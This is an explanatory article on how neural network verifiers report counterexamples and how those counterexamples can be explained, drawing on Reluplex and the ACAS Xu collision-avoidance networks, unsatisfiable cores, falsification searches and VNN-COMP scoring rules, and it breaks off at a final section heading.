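# Counterexamples in neural network verification and how they can be explained

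## What a neural network verifier reports when a property fails

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove mathematically that a trained neural network obeys a stated rule on every input in some region. Testing cannot guarantee this, because each test covers one input and the region usually contains infinitely many. The verifier can settle the question by proving the rule or by finding an input that breaks it, called a counterexample. It reports the counterexample as a list of numbers, one for each input variable, usually with no indication of why the network fails there.

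### Networks and safety properties

A feedforward network computes its output layer by layer. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the result through an activation function. In their survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) write layer i as z_i = σ(W_i z_{i−1} + b_i), where W_i holds the weights, b_i holds the biases and σ is the activation function. Without σ, the whole network would be a single linear function and would be easy to verify.

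The usual choice of σ in this literature is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), the function max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU neuron is active on a given input if its z is above zero, and inactive otherwise. This state is the neuron's activation phase. Once the phase of every neuron is fixed, each ReLU either copies its z or outputs zero, so the whole network is linear. The difficulty is that the phases change from input to input.

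A safety property consists of a region of inputs, X, and a set of allowed outputs, Y. A network f satisfies the property if f(x) lies in Y for every x in X. The most studied kind is local robustness. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image of a handwritten 7, where the region contains every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most a small amount ε, and the allowed outputs are those in which 7 still has the highest score. Engineers specify other properties for particular systems. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes one for the ACAS Xu networks, which advise unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. These networks must never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

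### The question the verifier answers

To decide whether a property holds, the verifier checks whether any input in the region produces an output that is not allowed. This question is called the verification query. If such an input exists, the answer is SAT, short for satisfiable, and the input is a counterexample. If none exists, the answer is UNSAT and the property holds. The terms come from logic solvers, which decide whether any assignment of values can satisfy every constraint in a list at once. Here the constraints describe a failure, so SAT means the property does not hold.

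Papers differ in whether Q stands for the desired or the undesired outputs. Li and Li (2025), in *MUC-G4*, use Q for the desired outputs and ask whether "P(x) and not Q(f(x))" can be true, where P defines the input region. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, use Q for the undesired outputs and ask whether f(x) can land in Q. The two questions are equivalent, but it is easy to get the sign wrong when moving between papers or writing a query by hand. Cordeiro and colleagues count this among the weaknesses of VNN-LIB, the standard language for such queries, because it accepts only the search for a satisfying input, so the writer has to negate the property first. If the writer forgets, the verifier returns SAT with an input that satisfies the property instead of a counterexample.

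SAT answers are common, at least on benchmarks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the field's annual contest, gave 1,182 SAT answers and 1,982 UNSAT answers on the main track. More than a third of its answers therefore reported violations. Participants propose the benchmarks and vote on them, so this share is weak evidence about networks in everyday use.

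An outsider can check a SAT answer more easily than an UNSAT one. For SAT, as Elboher and colleagues note, they only need to run the counterexample through the network and look at the output. An UNSAT answer is a claim about the entire region, and checking it takes a proof.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with three inputs, x1, x2 and x3, each between 0 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output:

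- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x2 + x3 − 1)
- y = h1 − h2

The safety property is that y is at most 0.5. Suppose a verifier returns SAT with the input (0.9, 0.1, 0.4). The neuron h1 receives 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which is positive, so it is active and passes on 0.8. The neuron h2 receives 0.1 + 0.4 − 1 = −0.5, which is negative, so it is inactive and passes on 0. The output is 0.8 − 0 = 0.8, which is 0.3 above the limit, so the counterexample is genuine.

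A verifier searches for the counterexample by encoding the network as a set of constraints that a solver can process. For the toy network, these are the bounds on the inputs, the two sums, the equation for y, the requirement that y exceed 0.5, and, for each ReLU, the condition that either z > 0 and h = z, or z ≤ 0 and h = 0. Li and Li use essentially this form (they count z = 0 as active, but the neuron's output is zero either way). The two ReLUs give four cases, each of which is a linear problem.

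| h1 | h2 | y equals | Is there an input with y > 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | x1 − x2 | yes, for example (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) |
| active | active | x1 − 2·x2 − x3 + 1 | yes, for example (1, 0.2, 1), where y = 0.6 |
| inactive | active | 1 − x2 − x3 | no, y is below 0 |
| inactive | inactive | 0 | no |

The verifier only has to determine whether a violating input exists, so it can stop at the first case that contains one. It therefore normally returns a single point. To return UNSAT, it would have had to rule out all four cases.

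### Complete and incomplete verifiers

A network with n ReLU neurons has up to 2^n cases, or roughly 2 × 10^90 for 300 neurons. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) found that solvers that enumerate the cases are practical only for very small networks. They also proved that the verification problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. Verifiers are therefore designed to avoid enumerating the cases, and many begin with a method that takes less computation.

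One method that needs little compute is interval bound propagation, which computes for each neuron a range guaranteed to contain its value. In the toy network, h1 and h2 both lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between −1 and 1. The upper bound is above 0.5, so the method cannot prove the property. It has not found a violating input either, so it reports "unknown".

Here the property is false, but a verifier can also return "unknown" for a true property. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give an example in which two inputs lie between −1 and 1, one neuron computes a = x1 + x2, another computes b = x1 − x2, and the next layer adds them. The sum is 2·x1, so it never exceeds 2. Interval propagation treats a and b as independent, so it adds their separate maximums of 2 and gets an upper bound of 4. It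 therefore cannot prove that the sum is at most 3, even though this is true.

Liu and colleagues define a verifier as *sound* if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does, and *complete* if it never returns "unknown" and every violation it reports is real. Interval propagation is sound but incomplete. Some incomplete verifiers do report violations, but if they search an approximate encoding, the reported assignment may violate the property only in the approximation. This is called a spurious counterexample. Elboher and colleagues describe refining the approximation and trying again when this happens.

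Incomplete methods can still find real violations. *E-Globe* (2026), which presents a verification method, classifies gradient-based attacks as incomplete. These attacks change an input step by step to push the network towards a wrong output. According to *E-Globe*, they can find concrete counterexamples, but they do not explore the whole region, so failing to find one does not prove that none exists.

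Complete verifiers usually use branch and bound. When the bounds are too loose to decide the query, the verifier splits it, for instance into one subproblem where a chosen neuron is active and another where it is inactive, and computes tighter bounds for each. It can also split the input region into smaller pieces. It repeats this until it has an answer or runs out of time.

A complete verifier is guaranteed to reach an answer only if it can run for as long as it needs, so a time limit can leave a query undecided. In one set of tests in the 2026 competition report, α,β-CROWN was given 60,000 robustness queries on six image classifiers, with 1,000 seconds for each query, and 2,994 of them timed out. That is about 5 percent overall, but over 14 percent for one of the networks. After a timeout, as after an "unknown" result, the user has neither a proof nor a counterexample, and so no established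 failure to explain.

### What the counterexample leaves open

Suppose the search finds the counterexample (0.9, 0.1, 0.4). The engineer can then be certain that the network violates the property, but much less certain what to do about it.

The list doesn't show that the three inputs contributed unequally to the violation. Raising x3 from 0.4 all the way to 1 only lowers the output from 0.8 to 0.7, which still violates the property, and no other permitted value of x3 would remove the violation. Raising x2 from 0.1 to 0.5 instead lowers the output to 0.4, which does remove it. The engineer can discover this by trying different values, which is quick with three inputs but impractical with the thousands of pixels in an image.

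The point also doesn't show how much of the region fails. Every input with x1 at least 0.9 and x2 at most 0.1 breaks the property, whatever x3 is, and so do inputs well outside that box, such as (0.6, 0, 1). But the verifier's output would have been the same if (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) were the only bad input in the cube. An engineer would want to treat those two situations differently, because a large failing region suggests a systematic fault in what the network learned, while an isolated point might never come up in operation.

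The network's internal behavior is easier to recover, but only in part. Running the counterexample through the network shows the phase of each neuron, with h1 active and h2 inactive. The table of cases shows that every violation needs h1 to be active, while h2 may be in either phase, which a single run cannot show. For a network with hundreds of neurons, one run produces hundreds of phases without showing which were necessary for the violation.

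### Unsatisfiable cores

Logic solvers have long had a way of picking out the part of a problem that is responsible for an answer. Consider a delivery with these constraints:

- The van cannot leave the depot before 9:00.
- The drive takes two hours.
- The parcel must arrive by 10:00.

No schedule satisfies all three constraints on the list. An unsatisfiable core is a subset of constraints that cannot all be satisfied together. If the dispatcher also requires the driver to be back by 18:00, the four constraints still form a core, but the return time is unnecessary because it has nothing to do with the conflict. A core is minimal if removing any one of its constraints makes the rest satisfiable. The three constraints on the list form a minimal core, because an earlier departure, a faster route or a later deadline would each make the delivery possible.

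*Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020) describes a minimal set of this kind as the common way to explain why a logical formula has no solution. *Leveraging Conflicting Constraints in Solving Vehicle Routing Problems* (2021), which uses such cores to plan real routes, includes the simplest method for extracting one, which is to remove a constraint, solve again, and leave the constraint out permanently if the contradiction remains. A minimal core is not always the smallest possible, because the same problem can have several minimal cores of different sizes. The method finds one of them, depending on the order in which it tries the constraints.

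A core explains a contradiction, but the constraints of a violated query have a solution, the counterexample, and therefore no core. Explaining the violation with a core requires a second query that fixes the inputs at the counterexample's values and asks whether the output could be allowed. For the toy network, this query combines x1 = 0.9, x2 = 0.1 and x3 = 0.4 with the network's equations and the requirement y ≤ 0.5. It is UNSAT, so it has a core, and the core can omit x3 = 0.4 as long as it keeps the general bound x3 ≤ 1. The core thus identifies x3 as incidental without trial and error.

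### What to ask of an explanation

An explanation of a violation should be true of the network, small, and usable by a person. A method can meet one of these requirements without meeting another, though they are easy to confuse.

Formal methods are strongest at ensuring that an explanation is true. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, requires every explanation to be faithful to the network's actual computation. It distinguishes faithfulness from legibility because a faithful account of a network's inner workings can be too large for anyone to understand. For example, every entry in a full list of neuron phases is correct, but few people could learn anything from the list.

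Size appeals to researchers as a measure of explanations because a program can count the input features or constraints and select the shorter list. Boumazouza and colleagues, whose method explains ordinary predictions rather than violations, hold that the most concise explanations are the most useful. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025), which also concerns predictions, more cautiously calls this a "typical assumption" of the literature. Counting features cannot test this assumption, because it is about what people find useful.

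In *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) tested how simplifying explanations affects people's understanding. Participants learned to classify flowers, mushrooms and cacti from explanations generated by a rule-based program, then classified new specimens without help. Some groups saw explanations with irrelevant details removed. Others saw explanations that merged details into broader concepts, such as "water or mud" for two habitats with the same consequence. Removing details made people answer faster, while merging them made answers more accurate. The study involved no neural network or safety violations, so its findings apply only loosely here, but they suggest that shortening an explanation doesn't necessarily help people understand it better.

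Whether an explanation is usable also depends on who is using it and what they have to do next. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, groups its quality criteria under content, presentation and user, and treats each as a matter of degree. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), which studied the detection of fake product reviews, warns against two kinds of explanation, those that are faithful to the model but unusable and those that are user-friendly but only weakly reflect what the model did. A verifier's counterexample is much closer to the unusable kind, because it is easy to confirm but gives an engineer no help in acting on it.

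## A single violating input: Reluplex and the collision avoidance networks

The ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks are the standard test case for neural network verifiers. Katz and colleagues used them in 2017 to test Reluplex, a verifier that could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods. The networks' inputs are physical quantities such as distance and speed, so an engineer can tell what situation a counterexample describes and judge whether it is dangerous.

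### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu takes measurements of its own aircraft (the ownship) and a nearby aircraft (the intruder) and advises the ownship whether to turn. Its designers computed the advice in advance and stored it in a lookup table of more than 2 GB. Certified aircraft hardware may not have that much memory, so they trained a neural network to reproduce the table. To make it faster, they then replaced that network with 45 networks, which together need less than 3 MB.

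Each network has five inputs:

- the distance to the intruder, in feet
- the bearing of the intruder, which is its direction as seen from the ownship's nose
- the relative heading, which is the direction the intruder is flying in compared with the ownship
- the ownship's speed, in feet per second
- the intruder's speed, in feet per second

Both angles are measured counterclockwise, so a positive bearing means the intruder is on the left. The system selects a network based on the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, for which the designers chose nine values between 0 and 100 seconds. For example, it uses network N2,3 when the previous advisory was "weak left" (the second value) and 5 seconds remain (the third value).

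Each network outputs a score for each of five advisories, and the advisory with the lowest score is selected. "Clear of conflict" means the ownship can stay on course. The other four are weak and strong turns to the left or right, at 1.5 degrees per second for a weak turn and 3 for a strong one. Each network has six hidden layers, with 300 ReLUs in total.

### Three of the ten properties

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties that, according to Cordeiro and colleagues, came from the engineers who designed the collision avoidance software. Three of them show how much test results can differ.

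| Property | Situation | Requirement | Result in Katz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Intruder at least 55,947.691 feet away and flying at 60 feet per second or less; ownship at 1,145 or more | "Clear of conflict" does not get the worst score | Violated on 35 of 36 networks |
| 3 | Intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (3.4°) of straight ahead and approaching almost head-on; ownship at 980 feet per second or more, intruder at 960 or more | "Clear of conflict" does not get the best score | Proved on all 42 networks tested |
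| 8 | Intruder up to 60,760 feet away, behind and to the right, on a nearly parallel course; both aircraft at 600 to 1,200 feet per second | The best score goes to "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Violated on N2,9, the only network tested |

The counterexample to property 8 was an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to remove it by retraining.

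### How Reluplex reaches a counterexample

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for finding values that satisfy a set of linear equations and bounds. Simplex keeps a value for every variable and corrects those that are out of bounds. Each correction can push another variable out of bounds, which simplex then corrects too. If a variable is out of bounds and no permitted change to the others can bring it back, the constraints have no solution.

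Simplex can handle the weighted sums in a network because they are linear, but it can't handle the ReLUs. Reluplex therefore gives each ReLU neuron two variables, one for the ReLU's input and one for its output. It temporarily allows the output variable to differ from the ReLU of the input variable. Once every variable is within its bounds, Reluplex picks a pair that is still inconsistent and changes one value to fit the other.

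Katz and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on a network with one input, x, and two hidden neurons, here called a and b. Neuron a receives x, neuron b receives −x, and the output y is the sum of the two neurons' outputs. The query is whether some x between 0 and 1 gives a y between 0.5 and 1. Reluplex starts with every value at zero and proceeds as follows.

| Step | x | a in | a out | b in | b out | y | What is still wrong |
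|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y is not the sum of a out and b out |
| Raise a out | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a out is not ReLU(a in) |
| Raise a in | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a in does not equal x |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b in does not equal −x |
| Lower b in | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

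Reluplex now returns SAT with x = 0.5. It did not have to consider the active and inactive cases of either neuron separately.

Any x from 0.5 to 1 would have been a correct answer. Reluplex returned 0.5 because it raised y only to the nearest permitted value, and the other variables changed to match. A user who sees only the answer cannot tell that it lies at the edge of the range.

Repairing pairs doesn't always work, since repairing one can break another. In the tests, when Reluplex had repaired the same pair five times, it split the problem on that neuron's phase, which settles the pair in each branch. After a split, Reluplex computes tighter bounds for the other neurons, which can determine their phases without further splits. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10 percent of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest.

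General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex on these networks. On eight simple queries, each with a four-hour limit, Reluplex found a solution to all eight, each within 93 seconds. Gurobi, a commercial optimizer, solved three, and the best of the four logic solvers solved two. The real properties were harder, and finding the counterexample to property 8 took Reluplex about 11 hours and 116,697 splits, with at most 69 active at once.

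### Searching first, proving later

A program that only looks for counterexamples can be much faster, because it doesn't have to prove that none exist. Current verifiers therefore usually begin with a quick search and start branch and bound only if the search fails.

The search needs a measure of how close an input is to violating the property. *SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021), a method for finding and removing violations, converts the property into a function that is negative exactly when the property fails. For the toy network, whose output y must be at most 0.5, this function is 0.5 − y. Any general optimization program can then search for an input that makes the function negative.

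Gradient-based search does this by calculating how the output responds to a small change in each input. Suppose it starts from (0.6, 0.4, 0.3) in the toy network, where h1 is active and h2 is inactive, so y = x1 − x2 = 0.2. The gradient shows that raising x1 or lowering x2 increases y, while a small change in x3 has no effect. Raising x1 and lowering x2 by 0.2 each leads to (0.8, 0.2, 0.3), which is a counterexample because y = 0.6. At (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), however, both neurons are inactive and the output is zero at every nearby point, so the gradient gives no direction. Such searches therefore usually try many starting points.

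Random sampling can find violating inputs without gradients. *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (Das and Mohalik, 2021) describes a search that runs a batch of random inputs through the network, keeps those closest to violating the property and shrinks the search region around them. In the paper's worked example, x1 lies between 4 and 6, x2 lies between 1 and 5, and the output must stay below 15. The first three samples are (4, 2), (6, 4) and (5, 4), with outputs 8, 14 and 13. The sample with the highest output has x1 = 6, so the program narrows the range of x1 until only 6 is left. It then samples (6, 5), whose output of 16 violates the property. The search can miss violating inputs if the narrowing excludes them.

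On the ACAS Xu networks, the sampling program found a counterexample in every case where the complete verifier nnenum had reported one, and it was usually faster. For property 2 on N2,9, it took half a second, compared with 50 seconds for nnenum. On N1,9, it also found a counterexample to property 7, which forbids strong turns when the vertical separation is large. Reluplex had timed out on that query.

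If the search finds nothing, the verifier turns to branch and bound. In the toy network, where interval bounds leave the property undecided, it might first split on h1. If h1 is inactive, y cannot exceed 0, so the verifier discards that branch. If h1 is active, y can still exceed 0.5, so the verifier splits again, this time on h2. With h2 inactive, y equals x1 − x2, and a linear solver finds its maximum of 1 at, for example, (1, 0, 0). In larger networks, a verifier often gets candidates from branches where some phases are still open. These can be spurious, so the verifier has to check them by running them through the real network.

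The gradient search stopped just past the limit, at y = 0.6, while the linear solver found the largest possible violation. Both points expose the same fault, so the values in a counterexample depend partly on the search method and may not be typical of the failure.

### From solver units to an encounter between aircraft

A counterexample for an ACAS Xu network is normally expressed in rescaled units. Each of the network's five inputs has its mean subtracted and is then divided by its range, which brings them all to a similar scale. Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the difference between the quantities engineers reason about and the numbers a network receives.

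The documentation for Vehicle, a language for writing network properties, gives the rescaling formula and the means. Code from CAISAR, a verification platform, reverses the formula by multiplying each value by the range and adding the mean. The distance bound in property 2, 55,947.691 feet, is a useful check on the conversion. The figure looks arbitrary because it is exactly 0.6 in solver units.

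*SpecRepair* includes a map of violations of property 2 on N2,1, the network for aircraft at the same height when the previous advisory was "weak left". The map fixes the relative heading and both speeds and lets the intruder's position vary. The conversion for a counterexample from this map looks like this, with the smallest distance that the property covers:

| Input | Solver value | Range | Mean | Physical value |
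|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.6 | 60,261 | 19,791.091 | 55,947.691 feet |
| Relative heading | −0.1944 | 2π | 0 | −1.22 radians, or −70° |
| Ownship speed | 0.4864 | 1,100 | 650 | 1,185 feet per second |
| Intruder speed | −0.49375 | 1,200 | 600 | 7.5 feet per second |

The solver values are hard to interpret, but the physical values describe a strange encounter. The intruder is 17 kilometers away and moving at a slow jogging pace. The ownship is flying faster than the speed of sound at sea level, but would need about 47 seconds to reach the intruder even if it flew straight at it. The network nevertheless gives "clear of conflict" the worst of the five scores, so its advisory is a turn.

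An engineer would probably not worry much about this. The turn is early and perhaps unnecessary, but the network has not missed a threat, and few unmanned aircraft fly that fast. Katz and colleagues also report that the violations of property 2 turned out to be acceptable. The networks have a strong bias toward repeating the previous advisory, so they may advise an aircraft that is already turning to continue even when the intruder is far away. This fits N2,1, where the previous advisory was "weak left".

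This explanation doesn't fit every violation, though. Katz and colleagues tested property 2 only on the 36 networks for which the previous advisory was a turn. Das and Mohalik tested all 45 and found violations on 43, so at least seven of those 43 networks had "clear of conflict" as the previous advisory. A bias toward repeating "clear of conflict" would improve that advisory's score, so the violations on these networks need another explanation.

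Properties 3 and 4 both forbid "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead. Das and Mohalik found that three networks violate each property. Katz and colleagues had proved both properties on 42 of the 45 networks, so the violations must be on the remaining three, N1,7, N1,8 and N1,9. These networks apply when the aircraft have 60 seconds or more before they lose vertical separation. "Clear of conflict" may be sensible advice then, because the aircraft are at different heights. If so, the mistake is in applying the properties to those networks. This can't be seen from the five inputs alone, because the time to loss of vertical separation is not one of them.

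### When experts dismiss a violation

Researchers can also derive properties from data instead of relying on engineers to specify them, as Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017) did in *DeepSafe*. They grouped about 2.7 million inputs with known correct advisories for one ACAS Xu network into clusters of nearby inputs, dividing each cluster until all its members had the same correct advisory. They then assumed that every other input close to a cluster's center should get that cluster's advisory too, and used Reluplex to look for exceptions in the 40 densest clusters.

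Reluplex proved 18 clusters free of exceptions and found exceptions in six. The networks' developers suggested counting an exception only if its relative heading and both speeds match those of nearby inputs that the network classifies correctly. Exceptions remained in four of the six clusters. Domain experts confirmed that these were valid but described them as small-range or border cases that were not interesting or crucial.

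Some of the exceptions look alarming. In two of the published examples, the network advised a strong left turn where the cluster's expected advisory was a strong right. But either turn may be safe near the boundary between two advisories, where the assumption that a whole cluster should get the same advice is least reliable. The experts' judgment is good evidence that a real counterexample can be unimportant, but it covers only a few clusters in one network. It also concerns single advisories, so it provides little evidence about whether the system as a whole prevents collisions.

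### Failures of the whole system

A collision depends on a sequence of advisories. The ownship turns, and a second later the system gives new advice for the changed situation, possibly from a different network. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, looked for sequences that end in a near collision, which they define as a horizontal distance of less than 500 feet with no vertical separation. They assumed conditions that favor the system: perfect sensors, an ownship that follows every advisory at once, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

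Bak and Tran's method works backward from the near collisions. For each group of these states, it computes where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and keeps only the positions from which the networks would have given the advice that leads there. It repeats this until no earlier states remain or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active. To keep the number of cases manageable, they rounded the networks' inputs. They then replayed each sequence on the original networks without rounding, and used finer rounding if the near collision did not occur. The first genuine failures usually appeared in less than a minute.

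In one of them, the system causes the collision. The intruder starts about 61,500 feet away, behind the ownship and to its left. It flies at 1,100 feet per second, and the ownship flies at 114. If neither aircraft turned, they would pass about 4,250 feet apart. After seven seconds, when they are 54,540 feet apart, the network advises a weak right turn. The system keeps the ownship turning right, and 54 seconds after the first turn the two aircraft are 253.5 feet apart.

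In solver units, the input that triggers the first turn is (0.577, 0.460, −0.047, −0.487, 0.417). None of the ten properties covers it, so a verifier checking them would not report it. N1,1, the network that gives the advice, passed properties 3 and 4.

Random simulation finds few of these failures. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters and found about 17 near collisions per batch when the aircraft flew at the same height. When the height difference was shrinking, most batches contained none. Nearly all the failures they found this way involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, but the backward search also found one with the ownship flying at 964 feet per second. They proved that the system with rounded inputs is safe for ownship speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, but the proof does not apply to the original networks.

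Another failure unfolds over 159 seconds. Near the end, the advisory switches from "weak left" to "strong right" just as the intruder passes directly behind the ownship. At that moment, the network's bearing input jumps from −180° to 180°, although the intruder has hardly moved. Bak and Tran consider this jump the probable reason for the near collision. A single counterexample from that moment would not have shown the jump, because it is only visible in comparison with the input one second earlier.

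## When a counterexample counts as valid: the VNN-COMP competition

Running a counterexample through the network is a reliable check when the output is far past the limit, like the toy network's 0.8. But if the output is barely past the limit, the violation may appear on one computer and not on another. The organizers of VNN-COMP, the annual contest for neural network verifiers, ran into this problem in 2025 and had to decide which counterexamples to accept.

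### What a tool submits

Seven tools completed the 2025 contest, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The organizers ran all of them on rented cloud machines of equal cost. For each query, a tool receives the network in ONNX (a common file format for trained networks), the property in VNN-LIB and a time limit. Related queries form a benchmark. The ACAS Xu benchmark has 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds each, covering properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six properties on one network each. In 2026, three tools answered all 186, including the query on property 8 that had taken Reluplex about 11 hours.

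A tool that reports a violation must also write the counterexample to a file. The file format resembles VNN-LIB, which names the inputs X0, X1, ... and the outputs Y0, Y1, .... For the toy network, the file would give X0 = 0.9, X1 = 0.1, X2 = 0.4 and Y0 = 0.8.

The output value is redundant, since anyone can compute it from the inputs. In 2025, some tools left it out, and others gave values that differed from those the organizers got with ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running such networks. The rules were unclear about how to handle these cases, so the organizers discarded all the submitted outputs and ran the inputs through ONNX Runtime themselves.

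### Scoring and the burden of proof

A correct answer earns 10 points, whether the tool proves the property or finds a violation. A timeout, a crash or an "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. Guessing therefore raises a tool's score on average only if it guesses right more than 15 times out of 16.

For most queries, the organizers don't know the correct answer. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must therefore support its claim with a counterexample. If the counterexample passes the check, every tool that answered UNSAT, meaning that no violation exists, was wrong. The organizers hope eventually to require proofs for UNSAT answers too.

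The rule can miss false proofs, because a tool loses points for one only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Otherwise the false proof earns 10 points, like any correct answer. The number of wrong answers in the results is therefore a minimum, and it depends on how strictly the organizers judge counterexamples.

### Why one input can have two outputs

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. The toy network shows this on the input (1, 0.35, 0.8). Its second neuron, h2, needs the value of x2 + x3 − 1, which a computer can work out in more than one order. These are the results in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic:

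| | Add x2 and x3 first | Subtract 1 from x3 first |
|---|---|---|
| First step | 0.35 + 0.8 = 1.15 | 0.8 − 1 = −0.19999999999999996 |
| h2 | 0.1499999999999999 | 0.15000000000000002 |
| h1 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| y = h1 − h2 | 0.5000000000000001 | 0.5 |
| Is y above 0.5? | yes | no |

In exact arithmetic y is 0.5, which the property allows. A computer that uses the first order nevertheless reports a violation.

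The discrepancy here is tiny, but larger networks can produce bigger ones. These networks usually compute with 32-bit numbers, which hold only about seven significant digits, and a single neuron may add thousands of terms. Graphics processors also split long sums into parts and compute them in parallel, so the order of addition can vary with the hardware and software.

### Two sets of results in 2025

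Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples violated the property while the tool was running but not when the organizers replayed them on different hardware. They had not noticed this in earlier contests, and they responded by scoring the results twice. The first rule required the replayed counterexample to violate the property exactly. The second allowed a tolerance of 0.000001, so for the toy network any output above 0.499999 would count as a violation.

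| Tool | Violations found, both rules | Proofs credited, zero tolerance | Proofs credited, small tolerance | Wrong answers, zero tolerance | Wrong answers, small tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,082 | 1,493 | 1,493 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,055 | 1,382 | 1,370 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,018 | 1,074 | 1,072 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 946 | 926 | 908 | 2 | 20 |
| nnenum | 786 | 810 | 810 | 0 | 0 |
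| NNV | 354 | 747 | 728 | 0 | 19 |
| SobolBox | 317 | 1,122 | 740 | 55 | 437 |

The total number of wrong answers rose from 62 to 495, and all 433 additional errors were proofs that had counted as correct under the strict rule. The numbers of violations credited to the tools stayed the same, even though the tolerance makes it easier for a counterexample to pass.

The SoundnessBench benchmark shows how this happened. All 50 of its properties are false, and α,β-CROWN earned points for 50 counterexamples under both rules. But under the strict rule, NeuralSAT also earned points for claiming to prove 12 of the same properties, and CORA for claiming to prove 18, so the organizers credited opposite answers to the same query. Apparently, a counterexample that failed the exact check kept its points but did not count as evidence against a proof. Under the second rule it did count, and all 30 claimed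 proofs became errors.

Most of the other new errors, 382 of them, came from SobolBox on safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers. SobolBox samples inputs, searches around the most extreme outputs and answers UNSAT if the output range it has seen contains no violation. Its developer describes these answers as unsound, so the errors are weak evidence about verifiers that compute real proofs. Another 19 errors came from NNV on a set of image classifiers. Under the strict rule, NNV had come first on that benchmark, with reported proofs for 190 of the 200 queries, but with the tolerance its score fell to −1,140 points. NNV includes a statistical method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain these errors. The last two errors were proofs by PyRAT.

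The tolerance can also cause a correct proof to be counted as an error. If the toy network's input region contained only the point (1, 0.35, 0.8), the property would be true, but that point would count as a counterexample under the second rule. The 30 proofs on SoundnessBench were certainly false, because its designers know the correct answers. The second rule alone doesn't establish whether the other 403 were false.

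The choice of rule hardly affected the ranking. NNV and nnenum swapped fifth and sixth place, and α,β-CROWN won either way.

### The compromise of 2026

For the July 2026 contest, the organizers replaced the two scorings with a single rule, which Ladner and colleagues describe. The input must lie within the permitted region, with no tolerance. A rounding error in the last digit can break this rule, because solvers often return points on the edge of a range, as Reluplex did with x = 0.5.

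The organizers then run the input through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime. The counterexample earns full points if the output violates the property exactly or misses a violation by no more than 0.0001. Only an exact violation refutes another tool's proof. A counterexample that fails both checks counts as a wrong answer.

This protects most, but not all, correct proofs from borderline counterexamples. In the earlier example, where the region contains only (1, 0.35, 0.8), ONNX Runtime would compute 0.5000000000000001 if it added x2 and x3 first. A tool that had correctly proved the property would then lose 150 points, although its proof would stand if ONNX Runtime used the other order. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that specifying the software makes such verdicts reproducible, but they still depend on the software.

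Thirteen tools took part in 2026, and eight of them gave a total of 1,135 wrong answers on the main track. Agate, a new tool, gave 955 of these. Its developer says a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples made them invalid. On safeNLP, Agate received 661 penalties, while the best tools found 662 violations, so Agate had probably detected nearly all of them but recorded the wrong numbers. The contest penalizes an invalid counterexample as heavily as a false proof, which is reasonable because a user who receives the wrong numbers can't confirm the violation either.

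NeuralSAT had 86 wrong answers on safeNLP and nnenum had 54, although neither had made any errors on that benchmark in 2025. The reports for both years list the same version of NeuralSAT, so the stricter check on inputs is a likely cause.

Vibecheck came second to α,β-CROWN but had no wrong answers, while α,β-CROWN had one. Vibecheck's developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

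### Planting counterexamples to catch false proofs

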